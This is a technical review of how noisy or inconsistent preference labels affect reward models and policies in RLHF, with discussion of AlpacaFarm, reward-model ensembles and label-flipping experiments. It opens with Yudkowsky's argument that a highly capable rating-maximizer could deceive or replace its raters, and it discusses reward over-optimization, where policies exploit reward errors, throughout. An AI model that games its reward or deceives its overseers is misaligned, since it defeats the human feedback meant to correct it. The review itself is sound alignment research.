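Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a broader argument about such errors in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons he expects advanced AI to be lethal. He argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". By his reasoning, a model that best predicts their ratings must also predict their mistakes, so it will give high scores to responses that fool people. He concludes that a system that perfectly learned and maximized human ratings would kill the raters.

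The first part of the argument closely matches the bonus model. A preference for padding is regular and easy to describe, and a reward model that predicts labels accurately has to learn it. The biases researchers have measured in human raters suggest that at least some human errors are like this.

The conclusion about lethal systems needs further assumptions. In the bonus model, a policy chooses among responses that its starting model might already write, and it is penalized for moving too far from that model. Yudkowsky describes a far more capable system with no such limit, which could get high ratings by deceiving or replacing its raters. The calculations in this section neither prove nor rule out that outcome.

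The argument about today's training is also open to challenge. Human error is partly random, and some of what looks like error is real disagreement. A moderate penalty can limit how far the policy exploits a small bonus, and a labeler with different biases can expose errors that most raters miss. The importance of these points depends on the size of each kind of error.

The two views lead to different predictions about replacing the labeler. If systematic error is the main problem, a more repeatable labeler with the same biases should produce a policy that is no better and possibly worse. A labeler with different biases should produce a policy with different faults, such as fewer confident falsehoods but more refusals. Yudkowsky's reasoning would also apply to an AI labeler if its errors were regular too.

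If random error is the main problem, a labeler that makes fewer random errors should help in the same way as collecting more labels. The improvement should be large when the dataset is small and shrink as the dataset grows, because averaging over many labels already removes most of the random error.

Both views are therefore consistent with an unchanged win rate in a project with plenty of labels. Varying the dataset size or measuring specific features such as padding would help to distinguish them. The choice of evaluators also matters, because people who prefer padded responses when labeling training data are likely to prefer them when judging the finished policy.

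## Simulated annotators with noise added on purpose

To test whether consistency itself matters, researchers need to vary it while keeping the labeler's preferences the same. They can't do this with a crowdworker, but they can with a simulated annotator, an AI labeler set up to imitate human raters. They can reverse some of its labels at random and compare policies trained on the clean and noisy labels.

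AlpacaFarm (Dubois et al., 2023) is the closest test of consistency so far. Its models are now several generations old, with policies that started from LLaMA 7B, a small open model, and the original GPT-4 as the best labeler. The experiment is still useful because the researchers trained policies on human labels, consistent AI labels and deliberately noisy AI labels, then had people judge the outputs of all three.

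### How AlpacaFarm imitated inconsistent raters

Dubois and colleagues wanted to let researchers develop training methods on cheap simulated labels before paying for human ones. The simulated labels therefore had to cause the same difficulties as human labels, including those from inconsistency.

To imitate disagreement between people, the researchers built a pool of 13 annotators. Five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The annotators also differed in their worked examples, prompt format and the number of pairs they judged at once. Two of the GPT-4 annotators had instructions to favor long or short responses. All 13 ran at a temperature of 1, so each could give different answers to the same prompt.

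To imitate how people sometimes contradict their own labels, the researchers then replaced half of the pool's labels with coin tosses. A coin toss matches the original label half the time, so this reversed 25% of the labels. It also halved the cost, since the pool had to label only half of the pairs.

For comparison, they used a single GPT-4 prompt at a temperature of 0. They measured each labeler's variance, which reflects random inconsistency, and its agreement with the majority choice of three people.

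| Labeler | Agreement with human majority | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 prompt | About 65% | 0.10 |
| Pool of 13, no flips | 65% | 0.26 |
| One person | 66% | 0.35 |
| Pool of 13, 25% flips | 57.5% (calculated) | 0.43 |

The flips lower the pool's agreement because a random label matches the human majority only half the time. Half the labels still agree 65% of the time and the other half agree 50%, for an average of 57.5%. Dubois and colleagues argue that the noisy pool is no less faithful to people, because the flips are not biased toward any kind of response and leave the underlying preferences unchanged.

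The single GPT-4 annotator was far more consistent than the human raters, but its variance of 0.10 is surprisingly high for a temperature of 0. The researchers randomized the order of the responses and put five pairs in each prompt. A preference for the first response, or the influence of the other pairs, could explain much of the variation.

The researchers also measured bias by comparing the majority of four simulated labels with the majority of four human labels. The two majorities differed on 38% of pairs for the pool without flips, 35% for the pool with flips and 33% for one of the best GPT-4 annotators. These rates are high partly because a majority of four people is itself unreliable when human variance is 0.35. If raters err independently, two groups of four people would differ on between 29% and 35% of pairs. The GPT-4 annotator therefore matched the human majority about as well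 as a second group of people would have.

### Over-optimization with and without flips

Dubois and colleagues trained a reward model on each set of labels and optimized against it with PPO, best-of-n sampling, and expert iteration. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Expert iteration fine-tunes the policy on responses chosen this way. The researchers then measured win rates against Davinci003 on 805 instructions as they increased the number of PPO steps or samples.

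With human labels and with noisy simulated labels, win rates rose at first and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising. With the consistent GPT-4 labels, win rates did not fall. A developer who relied on the GPT-4 labels would have concluded that optimizing for much longer was safe, and that best-of-1024 was much better than PPO. But when people judged the policies trained on human labels, they preferred PPO to Davinci003's responses 55% of the time and best-of-1024 51% of the time. Best-of-16 also scored 51%, so using 64 times as many samples brought no gain.

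The judges of each policy were the same kind as its labelers. People judged the policies trained on human labels, the pool without flips judged those trained on the noisy pool's labels, and GPT-4 judged those trained on GPT-4 labels. If GPT-4 wrongly favored some feature when labeling, it would probably favor it when judging too, so the win rate would not fall. The comparison can therefore detect harm from random errors much better than from systematic ones.

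Dubois and colleagues got clearer evidence about the flips from an ablation, a test that removes parts of a design to see which ones matter. Using best-of-n sampling, they compared the single GPT-4 annotator and the pool, each with and without flips. Without flips, win rates for both kept rising with more samples. Adding flips led to over-optimization in both, more strongly in the pool. The flips therefore caused most of the effect, and the variety of the 13 annotators was not enough to cause it alone.

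The theory in the previous section explains only part of this result. Random flips shrink the gaps between scores, but best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so the shrinkage can't explain the result. The flips must have led the reward model to rank some responses wrongly, which can happen when labels are limited. The researchers collected preferences on 10,000 instructions, and by that section's bound, 10,000 labels with a 25% flip rate carry about as much information as 2,500 clean ones.

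Less information by itself reduces the gain from sampling more responses but doesn't make quality fall. If the reward model's errors are normally distributed, unrelated to quality and as variable as quality, the best of 16 responses would be about 1.2 standard deviations better than average, and the best of 1,024 about 2.3. With a perfect reward model, the gains would be about 1.8 and 3.2. A fall in quality suggests that the largest errors occur on unusual responses, such as very long ones, which are more likely to appear in a larger sample.

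### Whether the flips match human noise

Dubois and colleagues tested flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%. They chose 25% because it was the lowest of these rates that produced over-optimization. They therefore tuned the noisy pool to show the effect, so the fact that it reproduced human over-optimization is not independent evidence that human noise was the cause.

The 25% flip rate was probably too high. The variance was 0.43 in the noisy pool and 0.26 in the clean pool, about equally far from the human figure of 0.35. If the annotators in a pool disagreed equally on every pair, a flip rate of about 12% would have matched the human variance.

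A flip rate of 17.5% would have raised the pool's variance to between 0.37 and 0.39, depending on whether its disagreement was spread evenly or concentrated in certain pairs. That is above the human level, yet this flip rate did not produce over-optimization. If the researchers applied the flips to the pool's labels, as seems likely, random inconsistency at the human level was not enough to cause over-optimization in their simulation. Other features of the human labels, such as errors that depend on the responses, may have contributed. A wider search might also have revealed over-optimization at 17.5%, since the effect grew roughly in step with the flip rate.

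### Policies judged by people

In a transfer test, Dubois and colleagues had people judge policies trained on each kind of label. The baseline was LLaMA 7B fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations, with no preference training.

| Policy | Win rate against Davinci003, judged by people |
|---|---|
| PPO on human labels | 55% |
| Best-of-16 on human labels | 51% |
| PPO on single GPT-4 labels | 50% |
| Baseline | 44% |
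| PPO on noisy simulated labels | 43% |

With 805 instructions, the standard error is about 1.7 points for each win rate and about 2.5 points for the difference between two win rates. The 7-point gap between GPT-4 labels and noisy labels is therefore unlikely to be due to the choice of instructions alone. The 5-point gap between human and GPT-4 labels is less certain, and the 1-point gap between noisy labels and the baseline could easily be chance. These standard errors don't account for variation between training runs.

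Dubois and colleagues conclude that a simulator that imitates people faithfully, noise included, is better for comparing training methods, while a single consistent annotator is better for training a policy that people will use. Their evidence for the first claim is good. Across 11 methods and models, rankings from the simulator and from people had a correlation of 0.98.

The 7-point gap in the second half, often taken as evidence that consistent labels make better policies, reflects more than the flips because the researchers also changed the annotators. The noisy labels came from 13 annotators built on three models, and eight of those annotators did not use GPT-4. The consistent labels came from a single GPT-4 prompt. Even without flips, the 13 annotators might have produced a policy that people liked less.

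The simulated judges' results suggest that this difference mattered. When the pool that supplied the noisy labels judged without flips, the PPO policy trained on those labels won 46.8% of comparisons, about 10 points more than the baseline's 36.7%. The policy trained on human labels improved by about 11 points when people judged it. The 25% flip rate had not stopped PPO from learning what the pool preferred, but people did not see the same improvement, which suggests that the pool's preferences differed systematically from theirs.

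The responses to "Who made Berlin?" show how the two sets of judges could differ. The baseline answered in one sentence that the German people had. The policy trained on noisy labels wrote a long history that included invented tribes and a Roman renaming of the city as "Berlinium". The policy trained on human labels also wrote a long answer, which mistakenly called Otto von Bismarck a mayor. Both are more detailed than the baseline's answer, but a judge who checked the facts would find more errors in the noisy-label policy's answer.

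### Other differences in the transfer test

Human labels produced the best policy even though they were much less consistent than GPT-4's. If consistency were the main influence on quality, GPT-4's labels should have produced a better policy than the human labels did. However, the judges were crowdworkers recruited in the same way as the human labelers, so the policy trained on human labels had an advantage because it was fitted to the preferences of the group that judged it.

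Some of those tastes have little to do with accuracy. People preferred the longer response in 62% of pairs, and the simulated annotators in 64%. For responses with a list, the figures were 69% and 63%. A policy could therefore raise its win rate with either kind of judge by writing longer answers and more lists.

Length may also explain an odd result in the main experiment, where people gave the PPO policy a higher win rate (55.1%) than ChatGPT (52.9%). The researchers suspect that they lowered ChatGPT's win rate by asking it to keep its answers under 1,000 characters.

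The researchers also set different penalties for moving away from the starting model, 0.02 for PPO on human labels and 0.002 for PPO on simulated labels. They explain that the right value depends on the scale of the reward model's scores and on when training stops. A lower penalty makes sense for noisy labels because flips shrink the scores, but the tenfold reduction may have more than offset the shrinkage. The paper gives no separate value for the GPT-4 run.

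Average response length is consistent with a looser penalty. The baseline averaged 278 characters. With simulated labels, the average reached 638 after 20 PPO steps and 863 after 80. With human labels, it was 683 after 40 steps, 624 after 80 and 496 after 200. The simulated run therefore moved further toward long responses, although a difference in the labelers' tastes could also have caused this.

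A cleaner test would train four policies, using GPT-4 labels and the pool's labels, each with and without flips, and choose the penalty the same way each time. People would then judge all four. Dubois and colleagues made these four sets of labels for the ablation, but only simulated annotators judged the results. No one appears to have published a repeat of the transfer test with newer models and human judges.

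### Tests with a known true score

Other researchers have avoided the problem of choosing judges by treating one model's scores as true quality. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton introduced this setup to study over-optimization. A large "gold" reward model labels pairs of responses in place of people, a smaller "proxy" reward model learns from those labels, and a policy trains against the proxy. The gold model then scores the policy's responses, so researchers can see when true quality starts to fall.

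Gao and his colleagues used labels without noise and still found over-optimization. Larger proxies and more data reduced it but never eliminated it. Consistent labels therefore don't guarantee that a policy will avoid over-optimization. The GPT-4 labels in AlpacaFarm might also have led to it if the researchers had optimized the policy further or used a smaller reward model.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) added reversed labels to this setup. Their gold model, a 7-billion-parameter reward model that the AlpacaFarm team had trained on human preferences, labeled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. The researchers then made a second version of the dataset with 25% of the labels reversed. The proxy models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

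The researchers chose a 25% error rate to reflect disagreement between human raters, which they say is often around 25% or more. But the rate at which two raters disagree is different from the rate at which each makes errors. If two raters err independently on 25% of pairs, they will agree on only 62.5% of them. To agree on 75%, each would need an error rate of about 15%. The simulated labels therefore represent raters near the bottom of the 60–75% range of human agreement that the researchers cite.

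Coste and colleagues used the flipped labels when they reproduced the earlier results with best-of-n sampling, because they had found over-optimization difficult to observe without flips, even though they could sample up to 12,500 responses per prompt. This matches the AlpacaFarm ablation, in which over-optimization appeared only with flips.

Even with no labels flipped, some single reward models over-optimized. Others did not, although all had trained on the same data and differed only in their random starting points and the order of the data. The model that did worst on held-out labels was one that did not over-optimize, so a reward model's fit to held-out labels was a poor predictor of how it would behave under optimization.

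To reduce over-optimization, the researchers trained five reward models on the same labels and combined their scores. They tested three methods:

- The simplest takes the average of the five scores.
- Worst-case optimization uses the lowest of the five.
- Uncertainty-weighted optimization takes the average and subtracts a penalty that grows with the disagreement between the models.

If four models score a response 1 and the fifth scores it 6, the average is 2, and training on that average could push the policy toward a response that only one model rates highly. Worst-case optimization uses the lowest score, 1. Uncertainty-weighted optimization with a penalty weight of 0.5 subtracts half the variance, which is 4, from the average and gives a score of 0.

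With best-of-n sampling and proxies of 44 million parameters, combining the models raised the final gold score over a single model's by about 30% on clean labels and about 75% on flipped labels. Averaging still over-optimized on the flipped labels, but the other two methods did not. With PPO, those two methods prevented over-optimization when paired with a small penalty of 0.01 for moving away from the starting model. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which substantially reduced the policy's final quality.

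The ensemble helps more when labels are flipped, which suggests that it corrects some of the errors that random noise causes. The models fit the noisy labels differently, so their disagreement shows where the reward is uncertain. All five models learn from the same labels, though, so they would probably share any systematic error in them.

The pattern also appeared in *InfoRM* (2024), which proposed a different way to train reward models. Flipping 25% of the labels made training against a standard 1.4-billion-parameter reward model much less stable and led to marked over-optimization. Strengthening the penalty helped at first.

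### Newer work on over-optimization

Studies from 2025 looked more closely at how the amount and freshness of labels affect over-optimization. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used AlpacaFarm's instructions and the same gold model as Coste and colleagues. They took labels directly from the gold model, without flipping any. They repeated the whole training cycle four times, each time collecting labels on 1,000 instructions with responses from the latest policy.

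Over-optimization became weaker with each round because the reward model was trained on the kinds of responses the policy had learned to write. Combining the labels from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones. Improvements became smaller after three rounds, and a little over-optimization remained after four with every method tested. The policies (410 million parameters) and proxy reward models (at most 160 million) were very small, so the results may not carry over to current assistants.

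*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) relabeled 20,000 AlpacaFarm examples with a gold model based on Llama 3 8B. The proxy reward model trained on these labels was less accurate than one trained on UltraFeedback, a larger dataset, and over-optimization began earlier. Worst-case optimization, which worked well for Coste and colleagues, also over-optimized here. Fewer labels can therefore have a similar effect to noisier ones, as the theory predicts. A project that switches to a more consistent labeler but collects too few labels might see no benefit.

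### Simulated teachers for robots

Researchers used noisy simulated labelers before they trained AI assistants on preferences from language models. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of them for simulated robots that learn to walk or handle objects from comparisons between short clips of their own behavior. Each task has a known true reward, so the researchers could measure final performance without human or AI judges.

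They started with a perfect labeler, called the oracle, and changed one feature at a time.

| Teacher | How it labels a pair of clips |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with the higher true reward |
| Stochastic | Prefers the better clip more often as the gap in reward grows |
| Mistake | Follows the oracle but reverses 10% of labels |
| Skip | Discards the pair if both clips have a low reward |
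| Equal | Calls a tie if the rewards are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |

The stochastic teacher follows the labeler-ability formula from the previous section, so it errs mostly on close pairs. The mistake teacher is just as likely to err on an obvious pair as on a close one. The myopic teacher errs systematically because it weights each step 10% less than the next one, so behavior ten steps before the end of the clip counts only about 35% as much as the final step.

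The researchers tested two learning algorithms on four tasks, with ten runs each. Both algorithms did fairly well when the labels were correct, but often did poorly with the mistake and stochastic teachers. Label smoothing, the same kind of correction that conservative DPO uses, did not solve the problem.

On a harder task, teaching a four-legged robot to walk, the equal and skip teachers worked better than the oracle. The oracle was always consistent and correct, but it had to pick a winner even when two clips were almost equally good. Calling a tie gave the algorithm more accurate information about the difference in quality. An AI labeler that always picks a winner could therefore be less useful than one that reports ties, even if the first never contradicts itself.

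Robots learning from a few thousand comparisons differ greatly from language models, so the size of these effects is weak evidence of how large they would be in assistants. The same oracle, skip, equal, myopic and mistake teachers have remained in use, for example in *RIME* (2024), a method for learning robot behavior from noisy preferences.

### More realistic noise

Many studies still flip labels uniformly at random, often in an existing dataset, as Wu did with human preferences. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes randomly reversing a fixed share of pairs as a standard protocol and says it represents labels that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory". Random reversal represents noisy labels much better than subjective or contradictory ones, because when people disagree over taste, their labels depend on the responses and on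 who is judging.

Some newer simulators make errors depend on the responses. *DxHF* (2025) tests an interface that breaks responses into separate claims for easier comparison. In its simulation, a language model first scores each response for helpfulness from 0 to 1. The annotator then chooses between responses, and a rationality setting determines how consistently it picks the higher-scoring one. Raising this setting makes the annotator more consistent without changing the scores. The comparison in AlpacaFarm's transfer test lacked this kind of control.

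The type of noise can change how well a remedy seems to work. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared its method with three others on randomly flipped labels and on flips that depended on features of the responses. Its method had the lowest error in both cases, but when the flips depended on features, its lead over one alternative grew by more than half and its lead over another shrank. In a separate simulation, one version of the method corrected between 27% and 85% of the flips, with more corrected when the flipped pairs were more clear-cut. Random flips reverse many clear-cut pairs, so they may make noisy labels look easier to repair than they are.

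Researchers can set the noise in simulated annotators to match estimates from real datasets. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimated each annotator's reliability in two collections of human preferences, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.646 in MultiPref and 0.617 in HelpSteer2, where individual annotators ranged from 0.479 to 0.699. If these scores are the probability of a correct label, the average annotator in both datasets was less reliable than a perfect labeler with 25% of its labels reversed, which would score 0.75.

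The estimates may overstate how careless people are. Two annotators with a reliability of 0.646 who made errors independently would agree on only about 54% of pairs, well below most of the human agreement rates reported earlier. Differences in taste probably account for some of the apparent unreliability. In MultiPref, the lowest scores came mainly from annotators whose estimates were unstable because they had labeled very few pairs.

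*AltRA-Test* (2026) goes furthest in separating the sources of disagreement. It simulates human annotators and an AI labeler at 25 combinations of noise levels. The AI labeler is noisier than the people in ten of them, less noisy in ten and equally noisy in five. Some simulations also give each human annotator a personal bias toward certain labels, and others add a bias that several annotators share. The simulations check a statistical test for deciding whether an AI judge can replace people, so the paper doesn't train policies on the simulated labels. A training experiment with the same controls could raise random error while holding shared bias fixed, and then do the reverse.

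## Experiments that corrupt or clean the labels

Researchers can also change how many labels are wrong in an existing set of comparisons while keeping the prompts and responses the same. Correcting labels is harder than reversing them at random, because someone has to know the right answers. Much of the evidence therefore concerns the damage that extra errors do, and researchers have to infer from it the benefit of removing errors.

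### Human mistakes in Atari games

In an early test, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play nine video games without access to the score (*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*). An annotator compared pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and a reward model learned from up to 6,800 of these comparisons. In most runs, the annotator was a program that always preferred the clip with the higher game reward. In others, it was a contractor with no experience of reinforcement learning.

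The contractors mislabeled 5–10% of pairs. To test how much this mattered, the researchers made the program mislabel pairs at different rates. Errors at the contractors' rate had little effect in most games but did serious damage in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare. In many pairs of clips from that game, neither clip contains any reward, so few labels carry useful information. This may be why a small number of wrong labels did so much harm.

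Agents trained on human labels did about as well as those trained on the program's labels in most games, but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Random labeling mistakes explain only part of this gap. In Montezuma's Revenge, the human annotator penalized the character's death, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the annotator rewarded hitting the ball more than scoring points. These preferences were consistent, so a more careful annotator with the same goals would have caused the same problems.

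The reward model's loss also assumed that the annotator answered at random 10% of the time, which is equivalent to a flip rate of 5%. This assumption may partly explain the agents' tolerance of mistakes.

### Accuracy and confidence

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They conclude that performance remains unaffected until 30–40% of the labels are wrong, but at 30% the models kept only between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy.

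Reporting accuracy as a percentage of its peak makes losses look small, because guessing alone gives 50% accuracy. A model that scores 70% with clean labels and keeps 95% of that scores 66.5%, losing about a sixth of its advantage over guessing. If it keeps only 78.9%, it scores about 55% and loses roughly three quarters of its advantage. The 78.9% figure came from Llama 2 7B trained on HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons that Anthropic released.

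The reward models also became less confident as the flip rate rose, with the predicted probability that the preferred response would win moving toward 50%. With UltraFeedback, this improved calibration because the model trained on the original labels had been overconfident. The average difference between predicted probability and actual accuracy fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when 30% of labels were wrong.

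The size of the datasets helps explain why accuracy held up. By the bound in the theory section, labels with a 30% flip rate carry about 16% as much information as clean ones. Shen and colleagues found that reward models could reach 95% of their full accuracy with 10–25% of HH-RLHF, so most of its labels added little accuracy. But three of the four models lost the largest share of their accuracy when trained on HH-RLHF. The researchers suspect that its labels were noisier to begin with, which would leave less room for further errors.

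### Score gaps in reward models

In 2026, Wu ran a more detailed experiment on HH-RLHF, in the same study that tested whether people notice switched choices. It used 160,800 pairs for training and 8,552 unflipped pairs for testing. The reward models were DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma 2, with 2 billion. The table shows the results for DeBERTa.

| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy | Advantage over guessing lost (calculated) | Correlation between length and score |
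|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | None | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 5% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 14% | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 26% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 100% | 0.15 |

The average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses fell much faster than accuracy. Wu fitted a curve to the results and estimated that the gap halves at a flip rate of 16.3% in the smaller model and 32.6% in the larger one. A quality check based on accuracy would probably miss label errors that had already halved the gap.

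If the order of the scores stays the same, a lower penalty can offset much of the shrinkage in the gap between them, so halving the gap doesn't mean the trained policy will be half as good. But with 10% of the labels flipped, the smaller model did change the order on 11.3% of the test pairs. Its accuracy barely moved because about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right.

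The estimate for the larger model is uncertain. According to the Bradley-Terry calculation, a 25% flip rate should shrink every gap by at least half, which fits the smaller model but not the larger one. Wu tested no flip rates between 30% and 50%, so the 32.6% figure depends on the shape of the fitted curve. The two models differ in design as well as size, so the comparison is weak evidence that larger reward models tolerate more errors.

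The scores became more strongly correlated with response length as the flip rate rose to 30%. At 50%, the labels contained no information and the scores were nearly equal, but their ranking still had a correlation of 0.39 with length. Wu compares this with 0.16 for clean labels, but the two figures are different kinds of correlation. Even so, random label errors can leave a reward model with a systematic preference that no labeler expressed.

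The unflipped labels contained errors too. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the human annotators on about 63% of pairs, which Wu takes to mean that 10–15% of the labels were already wrong. If both groups erred independently and equally often, the error rate would be about 25%, and flipping 16.3% of the labels would raise it to about 33%. The experiment therefore shows what happens when imperfect human labels get worse, and provides little evidence about a dataset with no errors.

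### Close pairs and clear pairs

Wu next chose which 30% of the labels to flip based on the score gap between the two responses in each pair. Flipping the labels with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models, while flipping those with the largest gaps left it largely intact. The smaller model changed its choice on 40% of test pairs when the smallest-gap labels were flipped, and on 23% when the largest-gap labels were flipped.

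This is surprising, because the Bradley-Terry model suggests the opposite. Reversing the label on a clear pair should push the scores strongly in the wrong direction, whereas the two responses in a close pair should have similar scores whichever one is labeled better. Wu argues that close pairs drive much of the learning, but doesn't explain how the gaps used to select the pairs were calculated, so the result is hard to interpret.

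The procedure also differs from ordinary carelessness because Wu reversed the human label on every one of the closest pairs. A rater who can't tell two responses apart will still pick the better one about half the time, so the reversals are closer to a systematic error than to guessing.

### Choosing responses with a corrupted reward model

Wu used best-of-n sampling to test whether flipped labels lead to worse responses. A small Gemma model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the highest-scoring one from groups of 1 to 64. A "gold" reward model then scored the selections. Selection raised the gold score by 0.335 with unflipped labels and by almost nothing when 50% of the labels were flipped.

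The gold judge was the same reward model trained on the unflipped human labels. The test therefore measures how far the flips moved the selections from the original model's, and any human errors that model had learned counted as quality. The test also favors the unflipped condition, because there the selecting model and the judge learned from the same labels.

Some of Wu's results were bound to happen. A reward model trained on labels with a 50% flip rate should do no better than random selection. Wu also warns that every reward model gave its selections higher scores as the number of candidates grew, even when quality did not improve. Any scorer would do this, because adding candidates to a group can never lower its highest score. The more informative result is that the gains shrank as the flip rate rose from 10% to 30%. Wu didn't train a policy with reinforcement learning.

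### Errors in graded labels

A label that records how much better one response is than another can get the amount wrong and still favor the right response. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on HelpSteer2, where human labels run from −3 (the first response is much worse) to +3 (much better). They replaced some labels with a random choice from the seven levels and tested Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of pairs, RewardBench and RM-Bench.

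| Labels replaced at random | Preferences reversed (calculated) | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

The researchers' claim that performance matches the clean baseline when they replace 25% of the labels holds on RM-Bench, but accuracy on RewardBench fell by 3.9 points. Replacing 25% of the labels reverses only about 11% of preferences and turns about another 4% into ties, because if the original label favored one response, three of the seven levels favor the other and one is a tie.

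Afsharrad and colleagues also tested what they call systematic shift noise, which moved a label one level up or down. Average accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, even when they shifted every label. However, each label was equally likely to move up or down, and a one-level shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverse it. The result therefore shows that reward models tolerate imprecise grades, but not that they tolerate biases such as a consistent preference for longer answers.

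Accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions rose from 80.4% to 88.1% when the researchers shifted every label, and it is hard to see how worse labels would cause that improvement. Chance differences between training runs may account for several percentage points in these results.

### How label errors affect win rates

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how label errors affect the trained policy on two tasks, summarization and helpful dialogue. An 11-billion-parameter gold reward model, trained on human preferences, supplied the correct labels. The researchers added errors to these labels and used direct preference optimization to train a 770-million-parameter policy. They then used the gold model to compare the policy's responses with those of the starting model and calculated a win rate.

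When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, each additional 10 percentage points of error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, another 10 points of error could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The policy still beat its starting model more than half the time with 45% of the labels wrong, but did slightly worse than the starting model when the labels were completely random.

The theory predicts this steepening. The policy can lose a lot of information at first without much harm, but at a flip rate of 40%, only about 4% of the information is left.

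Gao and colleagues cite studies in which roughly 20–40% of human and AI labels disagreed with a reference. Their results suggest that halving the error rate from 20% to 10% would raise the win rate by less than 10 points, but the same improvement could matter much more starting from 40%. These results come from small, older models and a judge that agreed perfectly with the clean labels, so they are a rough guide to a current project.

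The researchers also compared three kinds of error. The first flipped each label with equal probability. The second made flips more likely when two responses had similar gold scores. The third added random variation to each score before choosing the higher one. At the same error rate, all three did about the same harm. This conflicts with Wu's finding that errors on close pairs are much worse, but Wu reversed all of the closest labels, and these procedures left many of them correct.

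### Removing doubtful pairs

Gao and colleagues then tried to repair the damage by keeping only the pairs where the gold model was confident about which response was better. An 80% confidence threshold requires a score difference of at least 1.39, which excludes more than half of the pairs.

This filtering improved the policy when errors were concentrated on close pairs, even though it left less than half the data. It didn't help with uniform flips, because those are as common among clear pairs as among close ones. Much stricter filtering made the policy worse with every kind of error because too few pairs remained. Raising the penalty for moving away from the starting model generally didn't help and sometimes lowered the win rate.

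A real project couldn't copy this filter exactly, because the same gold model measured the confidence of each pair, supplied the correct labels and evaluated the finished policy. A filter based on an ordinary reward model would make mistakes and might keep pairs that the model labeled wrongly with high confidence. It would also tend to discard pairs on which people's tastes differ.

### Majority votes and relabeling

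A majority vote among several raters cleans labels more directly. If each rater is independently right on 78% of pairs, as in the earlier example, the majority of three is right on about 88%. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that this improvement would raise a policy's win rate by less than 10 points.

Spending the same money on labels for new pairs might help more. By the theoretical bound, three labels on three different pairs carry about two thirds more information than a majority vote on one pair, because every new pair adds information even if its label is less reliable. Voting makes more sense when prompts and responses are expensive to produce, or when the project needs to identify pairs that people disagree on.

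Experts who relabel a dataset can remove mistakes that most ordinary raters share, which a majority vote among those raters can't do. But experts and users may want different things from the assistant, much as the Atari contractors' goals differed from the game's score.

An AI model can relabel a large dataset cheaply, but the number of labels it changes is a poor measure of how many it corrects. Suppose, as before, that human raters are right on 78% of pairs and an AI labeler on 77%, with independent errors. Relabeling would change about 35% of the labels and slightly reduce the total number of correct ones.

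A project might do better to keep only the pairs on which the human and AI labels agree. In this example, about 65% of the pairs would remain, and about 92% of their labels would be right. The smaller dataset would carry nearly 50% more information than the original. This gain depends on the human and AI errors being independent. If people and the AI labeler both prefer padded responses, the filter will keep those mistakes and remove some of the labels that contradict them.

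### The UltraFeedback scoring bug

Label errors can come from software as well as from a labeler's judgment. Wu describes a bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI ratings. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

This doesn't mean nearly half of the pairwise labels were reversed. UltraFeedback has four responses to each prompt, so the highest-rated one can change while most of the other comparisons stay the same. The harm to a policy also depends on how a developer turns the ratings into pairs, because a method that always uses the top response is more exposed to the bug than one that compares all four.

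Software applies the same faulty rule every time, so a test of repeatability would not have revealed the bug. Comparing a sample of the final labels with human judgments would have been more likely to catch it. The case shows how easily a large labeling error can go unnoticed. It doesn't establish how much the error harmed the models trained on those labels, because Wu doesn't report whether retraining on the corrected ratings produced better policies.

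### Errors that a policy can exploit

Research on automatic verifiers provides clearer evidence about what happens when training continues with a faulty source of reward. A verifier is a program or model that checks whether a response is correct, for example by comparing it with an answer key or running tests on code. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in such verifiers, mostly excluding reward models trained on preferences.

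Random errors usually slowed learning without preventing it. In one study, reversing the rewards for 40% of questions lowered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's final score on a mathematics test from 75.9% to 72.0%. Other models were more sensitive to errors, and the training of Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

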